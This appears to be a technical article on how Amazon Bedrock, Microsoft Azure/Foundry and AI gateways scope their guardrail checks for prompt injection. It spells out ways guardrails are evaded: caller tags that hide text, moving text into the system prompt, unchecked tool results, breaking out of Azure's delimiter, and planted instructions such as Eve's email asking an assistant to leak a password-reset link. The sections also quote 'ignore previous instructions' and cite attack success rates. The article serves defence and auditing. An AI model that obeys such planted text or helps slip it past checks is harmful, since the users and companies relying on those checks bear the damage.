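| Test | Tool results unchecked | Tool results checked |
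|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier automated attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Controlling a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Using a web browser | 2.64% | 0% (with a check on tool calls as well) |

In both coding tests, the check removed more than three-quarters of the successful attacks. It worked less well for some models. For example, the stronger attacker's success rate against Claude Sonnet 5 without extended thinking fell only from 40.30 to 37.51 per cent. With repeated attempts, the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1 with the check on. These remaining successes are missed detections, because the check received the text.

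The 57 per cent figure overstates the weakness of Fable 5.1 itself. A separate classifier looks for dangerous cybersecurity requests and routes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was easier to inject. About 64 per cent of the requests in that test went to the older model, including every successful attack. The attacker also had advantages that real attackers usually lack, because Gray Swan had trained it on the same 40 scenarios and allowed it 200 attempts at each.

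Models have improved quickly on some of these tests. In February, VentureBeat reported from an earlier system card that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 worked 17.8 per cent of the time when the model controlled a computer through its screen, rising to 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 per cent. In September's test of the same kind of task, the attacker broke Fable 5.1 in two of 14 scenarios. The attacks may have differed, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already reached near-perfect scores on the commonly used robustness tests. Such scores on a fixed set of attacks don't show how well a model resists an attacker who writes new ones.

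People also plant such text outside the laboratory. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden instructions meant to make AI agents pay in cryptocurrency. This is evidence of attempts, but it doesn't establish how many agents paid. An insider can also make use of unmarked text. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) warns administrators about callers "bypassing guardrails using input tags".

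### What checking the reply recovers

The caller's marks limit what the guardrail checks in the request, but it still checks the text of the model's reply. If a planted help page made the cleaning company's assistant insult customers or recite somebody's home address, the filters for abuse and personal data could still catch it. The bucket question might also fail this check, since an answer would probably name both products. Blocking a reply costs the company more than blocking a prompt, because AWS charges for the model's work and both checks instead of only the input check.

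A reply can do harm without containing anything a filter would detect. In Arize's demonstration, the check on replies passed both the sales pitch and the request for an email address and ZIP code. Support staff routinely say such things, and only the company knows that it never told the assistant to say them.

Bedrock's grounding check may not help either. It can catch replies that depart from the assistant's sources, but a reply that repeats a planted instruction agrees with the page that contains it.

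Streaming can weaken the reply check further. According to AWS, Bedrock can either check each portion of a reply before sending it or send text immediately while the guardrail checks it in the background. In the second mode, a customer may read a sentence before the guardrail flags it.

The gap is largest when the assistant can act. Suppose the cleaning company gives it a tool for issuing refunds, and a planted passage leads the model to use it. The model calls the tool, the application pays the refund, and the model then writes a polite message saying that the refund is on its way. The guardrail checks that message and finds nothing wrong with it. Blocking the message would not stop the payment, which has already been made. Converse guardrails skip the arguments of tool calls, but a filter that read them would find an ordinary order number and a plausible amount. The refund is wrong because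 nobody entitled to it asked for it, and a content filter cannot detect that.

Real chatbots have shown this difference between words and actions. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) describes how the researcher Inti De Ceukelaire made customer-service chatbots send phishing emails from the companies' own addresses, using a common feature that emails a customer a transcript of the chat. Some of the chatbots did not properly check who was asking. A wider filter would not have supplied that check, so this was not a scope failure.

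A check on an action has to run before the tool does. In the browser test, Anthropic combined its inspection of tool results with a classifier that can block a dangerous tool call. None of 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, compared with 29 when both were off. The test doesn't separate the two, so we don't know how much the classifier contributed. The cleaning company could also build fixed rules into the refund tool, such as refunding only the card used for the purchase and sending large amounts to an employee for approval. Those rules would limit the loss whether the guardrail had skipped the planted passage or had inspected it and failed to flag it.

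## How Amazon lets administrators overrule the caller's marks

The cleaning company runs one assistant, so the developer who marks text for the guardrail to check probably knows what the unmarked text contains. A bank or a hospital group may run dozens of applications on Bedrock, written by teams that its security staff rarely meet. Amazon first let administrators in such organisations require a guardrail on every model call. It later let them decide whether a caller's marks could limit what that guardrail checks.

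### Requiring a guardrail by name

AWS customers control access through Identity and Access Management (IAM) rules, which allow or deny actions under stated conditions. In March 2025, AWS added a condition called `bedrock:GuardrailIdentifier` (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI*, 2025). When an administrator writes the required guardrail's ID into a rule, Bedrock rejects any InvokeModel or Converse request that names a different guardrail or none.

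The sample rules in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces IAM Policy-based enforcement to deliver safe AI interactions* (2025) contain one statement that allows calls naming the required guardrail and another that denies all other calls. The explicit denial overrides any other permission that would let a developer make those calls. The administrator can also specify which versions of the guardrail the rule accepts. People with editing rights can change the draft but not numbered versions, so a rule that accepts the draft lets them weaken the filter and still comply.

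The condition checks only which guardrail the request names, so the caller's marks still determine how much of the prompt that guardrail checks. AWS lists this as a known limitation of the feature, saying that a user "can strategically use input tags" to keep parts of a prompt away from the required guardrail. The "user" here is the caller, meaning whoever sends the request to Bedrock. Suppose a hospital's guardrail blocks patients' names, and a developer wants the model to summarise a ward list. If the developer tags only the words "Please summarise", Bedrock accepts the request because it names the right guardrail, but the personal-data filter checks only those two words of the prompt. The guardrail still checks the whole reply, so it may catch names that the summary repeats, but by then the model has processed the list.

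A developer can also create a gap by accident. InvokeModel's prompt-attack filter skips prompts that have no tags, so a developer who names the required guardrail but doesn't know about tags complies with the rule, yet the filter checks none of their prompts.

Two days after the announcement, たかくに (2025), in *[アップデート] Amazon Bedrock のモデル実行に Amazon Bedrock Guardrails の利用を強制する IAM 条件キーが登場しました*, tested the condition for the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, using a guardrail that banned a made-up word. Bedrock refused a request that named no guardrail. When the request named the right one, Bedrock answered a question about the blue sky and blocked the same question with the banned word added. The post warns that input tags may get around the check but does not test this. Its requests mark only the question, not the short system prompt, so the guardrail checked just 16 of 47 characters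 in the request that succeeded. That request still met the condition.

The condition also required the guardrail to belong to the same AWS account as the caller, so an organisation with forty accounts needed forty copies. Some Bedrock services, such as its managed agents, make several model calls on the caller's behalf and leave the guardrail off some of them. The condition blocks those calls, and the service stops working. AWS advised customers to use a separate role, or set of permissions, for such services, which keeps them running but exempts them from the requirement.

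### A setting to honor or ignore tags

Amazon's next design, still in preview in January 2026, no longer depended on the caller to name the guardrail. Bedrock applied it automatically to every model call in the accounts the administrator chose. The organisation's management account owned the guardrail, and a central policy could apply it to the whole organisation, a group of accounts or a single account. An account's administrator could also impose a guardrail on just that account.

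The central policy had a required setting called `input_tags`. The preview edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policy syntax and examples* defines its two possible values. Under "honor", the guardrail reads only the tagged text if a request contains tags. Under "ignore", it reads the whole request regardless of tags.

In its preview tutorial, AWS told administrators to choose "ignore" for this setting to stop member accounts from bypassing the guardrail. But the sample policy in the same step, as published in January, used "honor", and so did the sample in the syntax guide. An administrator who copied either sample and changed only the guardrail's ID would have made the guardrail compulsory but still let any caller limit what it inspected to a single word.

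The tutorial's last step would probably not have exposed the mistake. In that step, the administrator sends a request from a member account and confirms that the guardrail applies to the input and the output. An ordinary test prompt contains no tags, so the guardrail treats it the same way under both values. To see a difference, the administrator would have had to tag one harmless sentence and put a banned word outside the tags. Nobody has published how many organisations copied the sample, and the contradiction may have done little harm.

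The setting also could not treat messages and instructions differently, because one value covered the entire request. An administrator who chose "ignore" to have all messages checked also had every developer's instructions checked, and instructions tend to cause false alarms.

### Selective and comprehensive mode

Amazon released the system for general use on 3 April 2026, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) reports. AWS's *AccountEnforcedGuardrailOutputConfiguration* marks the old setting as deprecated, which usually means that developers should stop using it. In its place, the administrator chooses a mode for the system prompt and a mode for the messages. In comprehensive mode, the guardrail reads the whole field regardless of marks. In selective mode, it follows the caller's marks, and the result when there are none depends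 on the field. The current edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policy syntax and examples* gives these rules:

| Field | Mode | Caller marks some of the text | Caller marks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Comprehensive | Reads all | Reads all |
| System prompt | Selective | Reads the marked text | Reads nothing |
| Messages | Comprehensive | Reads all | Reads all |
| Messages | Selective | Reads the marked text | Reads all |

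In selective mode, the guardrail skips message text only if the caller has marked something else, but it skips the system prompt unless the caller marks it. If a developer forgets to add any marks, the guardrail therefore checks all the messages but not the system prompt.

In the cleaning company's assistant, each request has a 1,500-character system prompt and 13,200 characters of messages, including the customer's 200-character question. The table shows what share of the request a compulsory guardrail would read under each choice.

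| System prompt mode | Messages mode | Coverage if the caller marks only the question | Coverage if the caller marks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | Comprehensive | 100% | 100% |
| Selective | Comprehensive | 90% | 90% |
| Comprehensive | Selective | 12% | 100% |
| Selective | Selective | 1.4% | 90% |

If the messages are in selective mode, a single mark can cut coverage from 100 to 12 per cent. An administrator who tests with unmarked requests will see only 100 per cent coverage, as in the preview.

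Both fields of the central policy default to comprehensive mode when the administrator omits them. This improves on the preview, in which the administrator had to set a value and the sample used the weaker one. The two settings are also optional for a guardrail that an administrator imposes on a single account, but AWS doesn't state their defaults on its reference page, so it is safer to set both explicitly.

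The effect of comprehensive mode on InvokeModel calls is also somewhat unclear. An InvokeModel prompt may be a single string with no separate system prompt, and the syntax guide does not explain which of the two modes applies to such a string. The guide also does not mention the prompt-attack filter, which normally requires tags. If comprehensive mode turns that filter on for untagged prompts, it covers prompts that developers forgot to tag, but it may also block a bank's own instructions as an attack. An administrator can test whether it does by sending one untagged prompt with a known injection and another with ordinary developer instructions.

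### What Amazon's sample policy leaves unread

The sample in the current syntax guide puts the system prompt in selective mode and the messages in comprehensive mode. It covers every model except two embedding models, which turn text into numbers for searching.

Under this policy, the guardrail checks all ordinary message text, so a caller can no longer hide a document or an old turn by marking something else. It checks only the parts of the system prompt that the caller marks. This makes sense if developers write fixed instructions and the administrator mainly worries about end users.

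The arrangement works less well when the system prompt contains other people's text. If the cleaning company's developer moves the 9,000 characters of help pages there, perhaps because the model follows them more closely, coverage falls from 90 per cent to 29 per cent, even though the developer has changed no marks and broken no rule.

It offers even less protection against a caller who wants to avoid the guardrail. The caller can put the hospital's ward list in the system prompt and send "Please summarise the list" as the user message. The guardrail checks the whole message and finds nothing wrong. Moving the text from one field to another in effect recreates the tag bypass of 2025, and only the check on the reply remains.

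Turbot, which sells software for controlling cloud accounts, recommends a stricter arrangement. The preventive measures in the release notes for its *aws-prevention v5.4.0* include comprehensive mode for both fields and a rule that denies changes to the compulsory guardrail's configuration. The rule helps because comprehensive mode gives little protection against a developer who has permission to switch it off.

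Excluding a model has a larger effect than either mode, because the compulsory guardrail then reads none of the text sent to that model. The sample's two exclusions are justified because guardrails do not support embedding models, and in the preview a compulsory guardrail made calls to them fail with an error, according to AWS. But excluding a model that writes text would let any caller with access to that model avoid the guardrail. If a model appears in both the included and the excluded list, Bedrock excludes it.

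The administrator also has to create the guardrail and set up enforcement separately in each AWS region, meaning each geographic group of data centres. The sample policy lists only the Virginia region, so it does not apply to calls to a model in Frankfurt.

Mistakes in the guardrail's ID are easier to notice than mistakes in its scope. AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies* warns that a malformed ID makes every Bedrock call in the target organisation fail, which teams would presumably report within minutes. If an administrator chooses selective mode by mistake, every application keeps working, so there are no failed calls to alert anyone.

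### Amazon's reasons for each mode

AWS's launch post, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*, calls comprehensive mode the safer default for administrators who don't want to rely on callers to identify sensitive content. It recommends selective mode for administrators who trust callers to tag the right text and want to avoid unnecessary processing. These callers typically handle a mix of already checked text and new text from users.

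The argument for selective mode is strongest when the administrator knows the application. A team that checks each help page when an employee edits it has good reason not to pay for the same check on every question. For the cleaning company, content filters would cost fifteen times as much in comprehensive mode as they would if they checked only the marked question.

Selective mode is much weaker as a policy for a whole organisation, because the administrator would have to trust every team that uses Bedrock, now or in the future. Amazon lets administrators attach different policies to different accounts, so they could generally keep comprehensive mode and grant selective mode to the accounts of teams whose marking they have reviewed. They would need to repeat the review when an application changes, for example when its developer connects a new source of documents.

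Comprehensive mode only makes the guardrail inspect text it would otherwise skip. AWS says that Guardrails block "up to 88%" of harmful content, so even at that rate, about one harmful item in eight gets through after the filter inspects it.

### How several guardrails combine

The organisation and the account can each impose a guardrail on a request, and the caller can name a third in the request itself. Bedrock applies all of them, and if they treat the same thing differently, it uses the most restrictive treatment. AWS calls the result a union. If the organisation's guardrail masks phone numbers and the caller's blocks any message containing one, Bedrock should block the message.

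A caller can therefore add restrictions but cannot remove any. The organisation's guardrail still applies if the request names a very lenient guardrail or none. The 2025 condition instead required the caller to name the right guardrail and rejected requests that didn't.

The union combines the guardrails' rules, but each guardrail still checks only the text it covers, and only against its own rules. Suppose the cleaning company's organisation imposes a comprehensive guardrail against hate speech. The assistant's developer adds a guardrail that bans advice on mixing products, and marks only the customer's question. The help pages and conversation history would be checked for hate speech but not for advice on mixing products, because only the developer's guardrail has that rule and it checks only the question. The customer with the bucket question could still get past the ban when the input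 is checked.

Administrators therefore need to know what each guardrail checked. AWS's *GuardrailAssessment* describes a record that can include a guardrail's ID, version, origin, owner and metrics. Those metrics include Bedrock's coverage count, so the trace should show a separate count for each guardrail. Bedrock returns the trace to the caller, but an administrator can see it by turning on logging of model calls, which stores full requests and responses, including the trace. Both the trace and the logs can contain unmasked personal data.

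False alarms also add up when guardrails are combined. If each of three guardrails wrongly blocks 1 per cent of requests, together they block between 1 and 3 per cent, depending on how often they wrongly block the same requests. A developer can correct only the guardrail that the application supplies. If the organisation's guardrail keeps blocking an acceptable system prompt, the developer has to reword the prompt or persuade the administrator to change the policy.

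Amazon charges for each guardrail separately. The cleaning company would pay $2,400 per million requests for a comprehensive guardrail from the organisation and a developer's guardrail that reads only the question, if both used content filters. The developer's marks still save money on the developer's own guardrail, but they no longer reduce the larger bill, which is for the organisation's guardrail. The organisation's guardrail also counts against the calling account's quota, which limits how much text the account can have checked. If a central team widens the scope for everyone, individual teams may therefore find that their applications have reached the limit.

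Administrators cannot impose automated reasoning checks, which test a reply against a set of logical rules, because these checks do not work in compulsory guardrails. Developers can still use them in their own guardrails.

### Tool results and tool definitions

Amazon's documentation does not say whether comprehensive mode reads tool results. The syntax guide says the mode evaluates "all content regardless of guard content tags", which could include tool results, since Converse carries them inside messages. The Converse guide excludes the tool fields only for a guardrail that the caller specifies in the request. A compulsory guardrail comes from the administrator's policy, so it is unclear whether the exclusion applies.

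The narrower reading seems more likely, because comprehensive mode overrules the caller's marks, and a caller could never mark a tool result. The policy is even less likely to cover tool definitions, because it has settings only for the system prompt and the messages, and Converse keeps tool definitions in a separate field. Amazon's security team also describes tool traffic as a gap that remains after an organisation has made guardrails mandatory through IAM, although that description concerns the older method of enforcement.

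If the narrower reading is right, the guardrail could skip the travel assistant's guest reviews even when an administrator has chosen comprehensive mode for both fields. The setting's name would make this easy to miss. To check a given configuration, the administrator can ban a made-up word, put it in a tool result and send the request with both fields in comprehensive mode. If the model receives the word, the guardrail has skipped the result. The administrator can cover the other two fields by repeating the test with the word in a tool's description and then in the arguments of an earlier tool call.

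Amazon now offers administrators a separate control for this traffic. In June 2026, AWS added guardrails to the part of AgentCore, its platform for running agents, that decides which actions an agent may take (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). These guardrails can check the input to each call to a tool, model or other agent behind AgentCore's gateway, and the output of each authorised action. They could therefore check the travel assistant's hotel reviews before the model reads them, as long as the hotel search runs through the gateway. If the application runs the search in its own code and passes the reviews to Converse, this control never receives them.

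## Microsoft's document delimiters and tool checks

In Bedrock, marking one passage of a message makes the guardrail skip the unmarked passages. The filter that Microsoft runs with OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud service instead checks a fixed part of each request, and a mark adds a check on text that somebody else wrote. Adding a mark is therefore fairly safe, and the main risk is leaving one out.

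### What the filter reads by default

According to Microsoft, the filter on a chat request checks the latest "user" content for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It can also run Prompt Shields, Microsoft's detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections, on that content.

The rule most naturally means that the filter skips system messages and earlier turns unless they contain a marked document, though Microsoft does not say so outright. Microsoft's example request has a system message, a question, an answer and a second question, and the rule as written covers only the second question. Microsoft gives the same rule in its instructions for the older Foundry portal. But it elsewhere defines user input as "the prompt sent to a model or agent", which could mean the whole request. A developer can check by putting a sentence that the filter normally blocks into an earlier turn, followed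 by a harmless new question.

If the natural reading is right, the shop chatbot that kept refusing a customer because of one old question about bananas would not have that problem on Azure. But the input check would miss a request that a customer splits over several turns, as well as anything a customer adds to old turns that the application stores in the browser.

### Wrapping a document

To have the filter check a web page or an email for planted instructions, the caller wraps the text in a delimiter:

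`""" <documents> text of the document </documents> """`

Two checks then become available for the wrapped text. One looks for *indirect attacks*, Microsoft's term for indirect prompt injections. The other, groundedness detection, is Microsoft's counterpart to Bedrock's grounding check. It is still in preview and works only when the application streams the reply. The delimiter can go in the user or system message, and Microsoft gives an example of each.

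Developers who wrap documents in delimiters must also turn on the indirect-attack check, which is optional. The API version may matter too. Microsoft recommends 2024-02-01 for production but tells developers to use 2024-04-01-preview or later for indirect attacks. The second recommendation appears in a discussion of annotations, the findings that the filter returns with each response, so the older version might run the check without reporting it. A team using the older version should test the check by planting an instruction in a document.

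The caller also has to escape the document for JSON, the text format of the request, by replacing line breaks, quotation marks and some letters with codes. In Microsoft's example, the greeting "Hello José," and the line break after it become `Hello Jos\u00E9,\n`. The request itself contains each of those backslashes twice, because Azure decodes the request once on arrival and would otherwise turn the codes back into the original characters. If an application escapes every letter outside the English alphabet this way, a page in Russian becomes about five times as long.

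Microsoft says that escaping lets its safety system parse the document, but doesn't say what happens when parsing fails. An error message would alert the developer, but if parsing failed silently, the document would go unchecked even though the developer had marked it with delimiters.

Escaping may also make the delimiter harder to break out of. Azure's delimiter is public and, unlike Bedrock's tags, has no random suffix, so someone writing a web page could include the closing tag to end the wrapped passage early. Escaping puts a backslash before every quotation mark in the page, so the page cannot reproduce the closing tag followed by three plain quotation marks. This prevents the attack only if the filter matches that whole sequence rather than the tag alone, so removing the tag from documents before wrapping them is an easy precaution.

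An end user could also type the delimiter around an abusive message. Microsoft says the document checks run "in addition to" those on the latest user content, so the filter for hate and violence probably still checks wrapped text in the user message. Applications can avoid relying on this by removing delimiters from user input.

A document's position matters as much as its delimiter. The table shows how much of the cleaning company's 14,700-character request each check would inspect, assuming the filter skips system messages and earlier turns.

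| Where the 9,000 characters of help pages go | Checks for harmful content and user attacks | Check for indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| User message, not wrapped | 63% | 0% |
| User message, wrapped | Probably 63% | 61% |
| System message, not wrapped | 1.4% | 0% |
| System message, wrapped | 1.4% | 61% |

In its description of the filter, Microsoft confirms the zeros by stating that indirect attacks can be detected only in text formatted as a document. The filter doesn't check a help page in the system message if the page lacks document delimiters. It does check such a page in the user message, but as if the customer had written it.

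### Why user messages and documents need different checks

Microsoft separates user prompt attacks from indirect attacks because the attackers differ. In a user prompt attack, Microsoft's term for direct injections and jailbreaks, the attacker is the end user. In an indirect attack, an outside author tries to pass off text as the user's command to gain access to whatever the user's assistant can reach.

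Microsoft gives the example of Bob, who uses an assistant to summarise long email threads. An attacker, Eve, sends Bob an ordinary-looking email. Near the end, she includes an instruction for the assistant to find a password-reset message and send the link in it to her website. The application builds its prompt by pasting the email after the words "Generate a summary of the following email". The model then receives two instructions, with no reliable sign that the second is part of the email.

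The two kinds of attack also tend to use different language. Microsoft lists four kinds of user prompt attack: attempts to change the system's rules, fake conversations inside a single message, role-play, and text in code or cipher. In documents, Prompt Shields checks for all four and also for commands that don't belong there, such as an order to delete data or to announce a security breach on the company blog. A request to forward recent important emails to a certain address is harmless when Bob types it but an attack when it appears in an email from Eve.

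If the caller submits a document as the user's text, Prompt Shields may therefore pass a plainly worded command, because users give commands all the time. An injection that says "ignore previous instructions" might still be flagged, but a careful attacker doesn't need to write that. The opposite mistake, submitting the user's text as a document, is easier to notice. A customer's message "Cancel my order and refund my card" then looks like a planted command and may cause a false alarm. The document check should still catch real user attacks, since it covers their language too.

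Some text fits neither category. If a customer pastes a supplier's email into the chat and asks for a summary, the application can't reliably tell where the customer's own words end. It could offer a separate box for pasted text and wrap the contents in document delimiters, but some customers will ignore the box.

### Prompt Shields as a separate service

Callers can also send text to Prompt Shields directly and run the model themselves. The request has a `userPrompt` field for one piece of text and a `documents` field for a list. The service doesn't block anything itself. According to Microsoft, it returns a true-or-false result for the user's text and another for each document, so an application can drop a flagged document and keep the rest.

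Microsoft's instructions mark both fields as required. *Azure Prompt Shields*, Mozilla.ai's guide to its software for calling the service, requires at least one of them and explains that the service analyses only the text supplied. The request has no field for a system prompt, earlier turns or tool definitions. The guide recommends submitting tool results as documents, which suits them because outside authors may have written them.

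Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* lists excessive length among the causes of a rejected request, so the caller has to split a long document or leave some of it out. Splitting can cut an instruction in half, and the service cannot detect that text has been left out. Microsoft also trained and tested the detector on only eight languages, and warns that its quality varies in others. A planted instruction in another language, such as Russian, may get past the detector even when the caller submits it correctly.

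### The cost of a forgotten mark

Suppose a caller puts a question and five retrieved documents into one user message. The table compares how Bedrock's Converse interface and Azure OpenAI handle the message when the caller marks different parts of it and the relevant checks are turned on.

| What the caller marks | Bedrock Converse | Azure OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Reads the question and all five documents | Checks no document for indirect attacks |
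| Four documents | Skips the fifth document and the question | Checks four documents for indirect attacks and still checks the question |
| All five documents | Skips the question | Checks all five for indirect attacks and still checks the question |

If a developer forgets to mark any content, Bedrock's Converse API is safer because the guardrail still checks all the messages. Azure's indirect-attack check detects nothing in that case and gives no warning, much like Bedrock's prompt-attack filter when an InvokeModel prompt has no tags.

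A developer who marks only some of the text is better off with Azure, because when a document is left unwrapped, Azure skips only the checks meant for documents. However, those include the most important check for text from outside authors.

Azure also gives the developer less help in finding the mistake. Its annotations list what the filter found in each category, but Microsoft's sample response doesn't include a count of characters read, which Bedrock provides. The best place for a safeguard is the application's own code, where a single function can fetch all outside text and wrap it in the delimiter before passing it on, so that individual developers don't need to remember to do it.

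### Four checkpoints for agents

Delimiters suit an application that collects its documents before it calls the model. An agent keeps fetching new text as it works, and Foundry's guardrails let a customer attach checks at different stages. Each control in a guardrail specifies a risk, an action, and one or more of four *intervention points* where the filter looks for the risk: user input, tool call, tool response and final output. For models, the action can be either to report a finding or to both report and block it, but agents support only blocking.

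Microsoft (2025) extended guardrails from models to agents and added the two tool points in November 2025. As of June 2026, agent guardrails were still in preview, and the tool points worked only for agents. Agent guardrails cover only agents built in Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service, so an agent built elsewhere and registered with Foundry doesn't get these checks.

A customer cannot attach every risk to every point. When someone creates a control, the portal recommends points for the chosen risk and leaves out those that don't apply to it.

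| Risk | Models | Agents | Where Foundry looks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, sexual content, self-harm, violence | Yes | Yes | User input and output; Microsoft's violence example implies the tool points too |
| User prompt attacks | Yes | Yes | User input only |
| Indirect attacks | Yes | Yes | User input and, for agents, tool responses |
| Groundedness (preview) | Yes | No | The reply, compared with wrapped documents |
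| Task adherence (preview) | Yes | Yes | The agent's next proposed action |

Task adherence checks whether an agent's proposed action has drifted from its task. This is closer than a content filter to what the cleaning company's refund tool needs. Foundry can also look for personal data and copyrighted text or code.

For the travel assistant, the tool-response point would cover the guest reviews, which a guardrail named in a Converse request skips. The developer doesn't have to wrap each review, but someone must first attach the indirect-attack control to that point.

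Microsoft estimates that guardrails add 50 to 100 milliseconds per intervention point. If the travel assistant makes ten searches before answering, it passes 22 points: one user input, ten tool calls, ten tool responses and one output. Run one after another, these checks add 1.1 to 2.2 seconds, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for checking only the user input and output. Microsoft advises busy applications to start with "essential controls only", and a developer in a hurry may leave out the tool checks as a result. The tool-response check is probably the most important one to keep if the agent reads text written by strangers.

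### Spotlighting and the guided setup

Foundry has another defence against indirect attacks, called Spotlighting, which converts a document into base-64 before the model receives it. Base-64 represents ordinary text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The encoding marks the document for the model as less trustworthy than the user's request or the system prompt, so Spotlighting doesn't depend on a detector recognising the attack.

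Base-64 encoding makes English text about a third longer, so the cleaning company's help pages would grow from 9,000 to 12,000 characters. Microsoft warns that this raises token costs and can push large documents over the input limit. The model also occasionally mentions the encoding in its reply, which would confuse customers. Spotlighting is in preview and off by default.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether agents can use Spotlighting. The overview of guardrails lists it for models only and warns that such controls "don't take effect" on an agent. But Microsoft's guided setup, which recommends controls based on an agent's users, data and tools, enables Spotlighting and validation of tool responses if the customer answers that the agent calls external tools. One of these pages may be out of date. Until Microsoft resolves this, a customer should not count on Spotlighting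 just because the setup lists it.

Microsoft (2026) released the guided setup as a public preview in June and says it requires no security expertise. The setup is a sensible way to choose a scope because its questions cover where text comes from and what the agent can do with it. Its weakness is that the answers describe the agent only as it was at setup. If a developer later connects a web search to an agent that had no tools, someone has to revise the guardrail.

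### Who chooses the guardrail

Creating or changing a guardrail requires Microsoft's Foundry Account Owner role or a higher one, so in a large organisation an administrator will often do it. The caller can still replace the guardrail assigned to the model for a single request by naming a different one in the `x-policy-id` header.

In Bedrock, a caller's guardrail can only add restrictions to a compulsory one. On Azure, a caller could use the header to switch to a guardrail that lacks the indirect-attack check, if the account has one. Switching cannot remove the four harmful-content checks unless Microsoft has approved the customer to turn them off. Microsoft also lets administrators require minimum controls for model deployments across a subscription or resource group. They should test whether the minimum still applies when a request names a weaker guardrail.

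Assigning a guardrail to an agent has a similar effect, because it fully replaces the underlying model's guardrail. Suppose the model's guardrail checks user input for indirect attacks, and a developer gives the agent a new guardrail that checks only tool responses for them. The agent's user input is then no longer checked for indirect attacks. An agent with no guardrail of its own normally inherits the model's, and a guardrail designed for a plain chatbot may contain no tool controls.

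Hosted agents, which run a customer's own code on Microsoft's servers, have a different default. According to Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent*, an agent whose definition omits the optional `rai_config` setting runs without a content safety guardrail. If the developer includes the setting but names no policy, Microsoft applies its default guardrail. Omitting the setting can therefore remove the agent's checks on both prompts and responses, although a guardrail on the model may still check the calls the agent's code makes to it. Before release, developers can retrieve the agent's definition to check for the setting, then send a prompt that the guardrail should block.

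## Scope settings and unread tool results in AI gateways

An organisation that uses models from several companies can put an AI gateway in front of all of them and attach its safety filter there. The gateway's administrator chooses what the filter reads, so developers don't have to mark anything. But the filter can read only the text that the gateway's code extracts from each request. In June 2026, a contributor to the open-source gateway LiteLLM reported that its code was skipping tool results.

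### How a gateway copies text and writes changes back

LiteLLM works with any filter that follows the format in LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API*. When a request arrives, the gateway copies each passage of text it finds into a list called `texts`. It puts tool definitions and tool calls into separate lists, and for chat requests it can add a copy of the whole conversation. The filter responds with an instruction to send the request, block it, or send it with changes. To make changes, the filter returns an edited `texts` list, and the gateway writes the edits back into the request.

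Suppose a customer's message, "My email is ana@example.com", is the third passage in the list. The filter returns "My email is [REDACTED EMAIL]" in third place, and the gateway puts that text into the message, so the model never receives the address. This works only if the edited list has the same number of entries as the original, in the same order. If a filter breaks this rule on OpenAI's Responses interface by returning one entry per message, LiteLLM rejects the request with an error instead of sending it unedited.

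A filter can read only what the gateway sends it. The vendor Fiddler scans the `texts` list and the arguments of tool calls, and uses the copy of the conversation only to decide which passages to scan first. Another vendor, NeuralTrust, says it covers tool content "when LiteLLM includes it in the extracted messages". Neither company can guarantee on its own that its filter reads tool results.

A filter may also skip some of the text it receives. By default, Fiddler scans up to 50,000 characters per request, starting with the newest. If an agent's request is 120,000 characters long, the filter scans at most 42 per cent of it. The default setting lets such a request through, and the gateway gets an ordinary reply that doesn't indicate the scan was incomplete. The administrator can choose a stricter setting that blocks the request.

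LiteLLM handles outages more strictly, blocking the request by default if the filter is unreachable or returns an error. That default doesn't help when the gateway leaves a passage out of the list, because no error occurs.

Callers can also keep some control. According to LiteLLM's *Guardrails*, an administrator makes a filter run on every request by turning on the `default_on` setting. Without it, the filter runs only on requests that name it. LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS*, a guide to using a filter from Palo Alto Networks, warns that when LiteLLM runs a tool itself, it may not carry the caller's choice of filter over to the tool call.

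### Scope settings in four gateways

Kong, agentgateway, WSO2 and MuleSoft all offer gateways that can send text to an Amazon Bedrock guardrail. The same guardrail could inspect different parts of the same request depending on the gateway. The table compares Kong's settings with those in agentgateway's *About guardrails*, WSO2's *AWS Bedrock Guardrail* and MuleSoft's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Policy*.

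| Gateway | What the guardrail reads in a request | What it reads in a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Kong | The user's text alone, or the full exchange | Nothing by default; the administrator can add replies |
| agentgateway | By default, the system prompt, messages and tool results | By default, message text, unless the reply is streamed |
| WSO2 | The whole request body, or one part that the administrator selects | The whole reply, or one part that the administrator selects |
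| MuleSoft | The "user prompt" | The reply, unless it is streamed |

Kong's wider setting includes the system prompt and the model's own messages, but Kong doesn't say whether it includes tool results. MuleSoft doesn't define "user prompt", which could mean the latest message or everything the user has typed. An administrator who depends on either setting needs to test what it covers.

WSO2's setting is flexible but easy to get wrong. The administrator writes a path to one value in the request body, such as `$.messages[0].content` for the first message or `$.messages[-1].content` for the last. WSO2's sample configurations use the first message. The accompanying test requests contain only one message, from the user, so the guardrail checks the right text and the tests work.

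In a real application, the first message may not come from the user. In OpenAI's format, the cleaning company's assistant would send its 1,500-character system prompt first. With WSO2's sample path, the guardrail would read only that prompt, which the developer wrote and which makes up 10 per cent of the request. It would never read a customer's question.

Selecting the last message works better, even for a simple agent. If the travel assistant calls one tool at a time, each result arrives as the last message of the next request, so the guardrail reads every result once. But if the model calls two tools at once, the application adds two results to the conversation and the guardrail reads only the second. Leaving the path empty avoids both problems, because the guardrail reads the whole request body, including its field names and punctuation.

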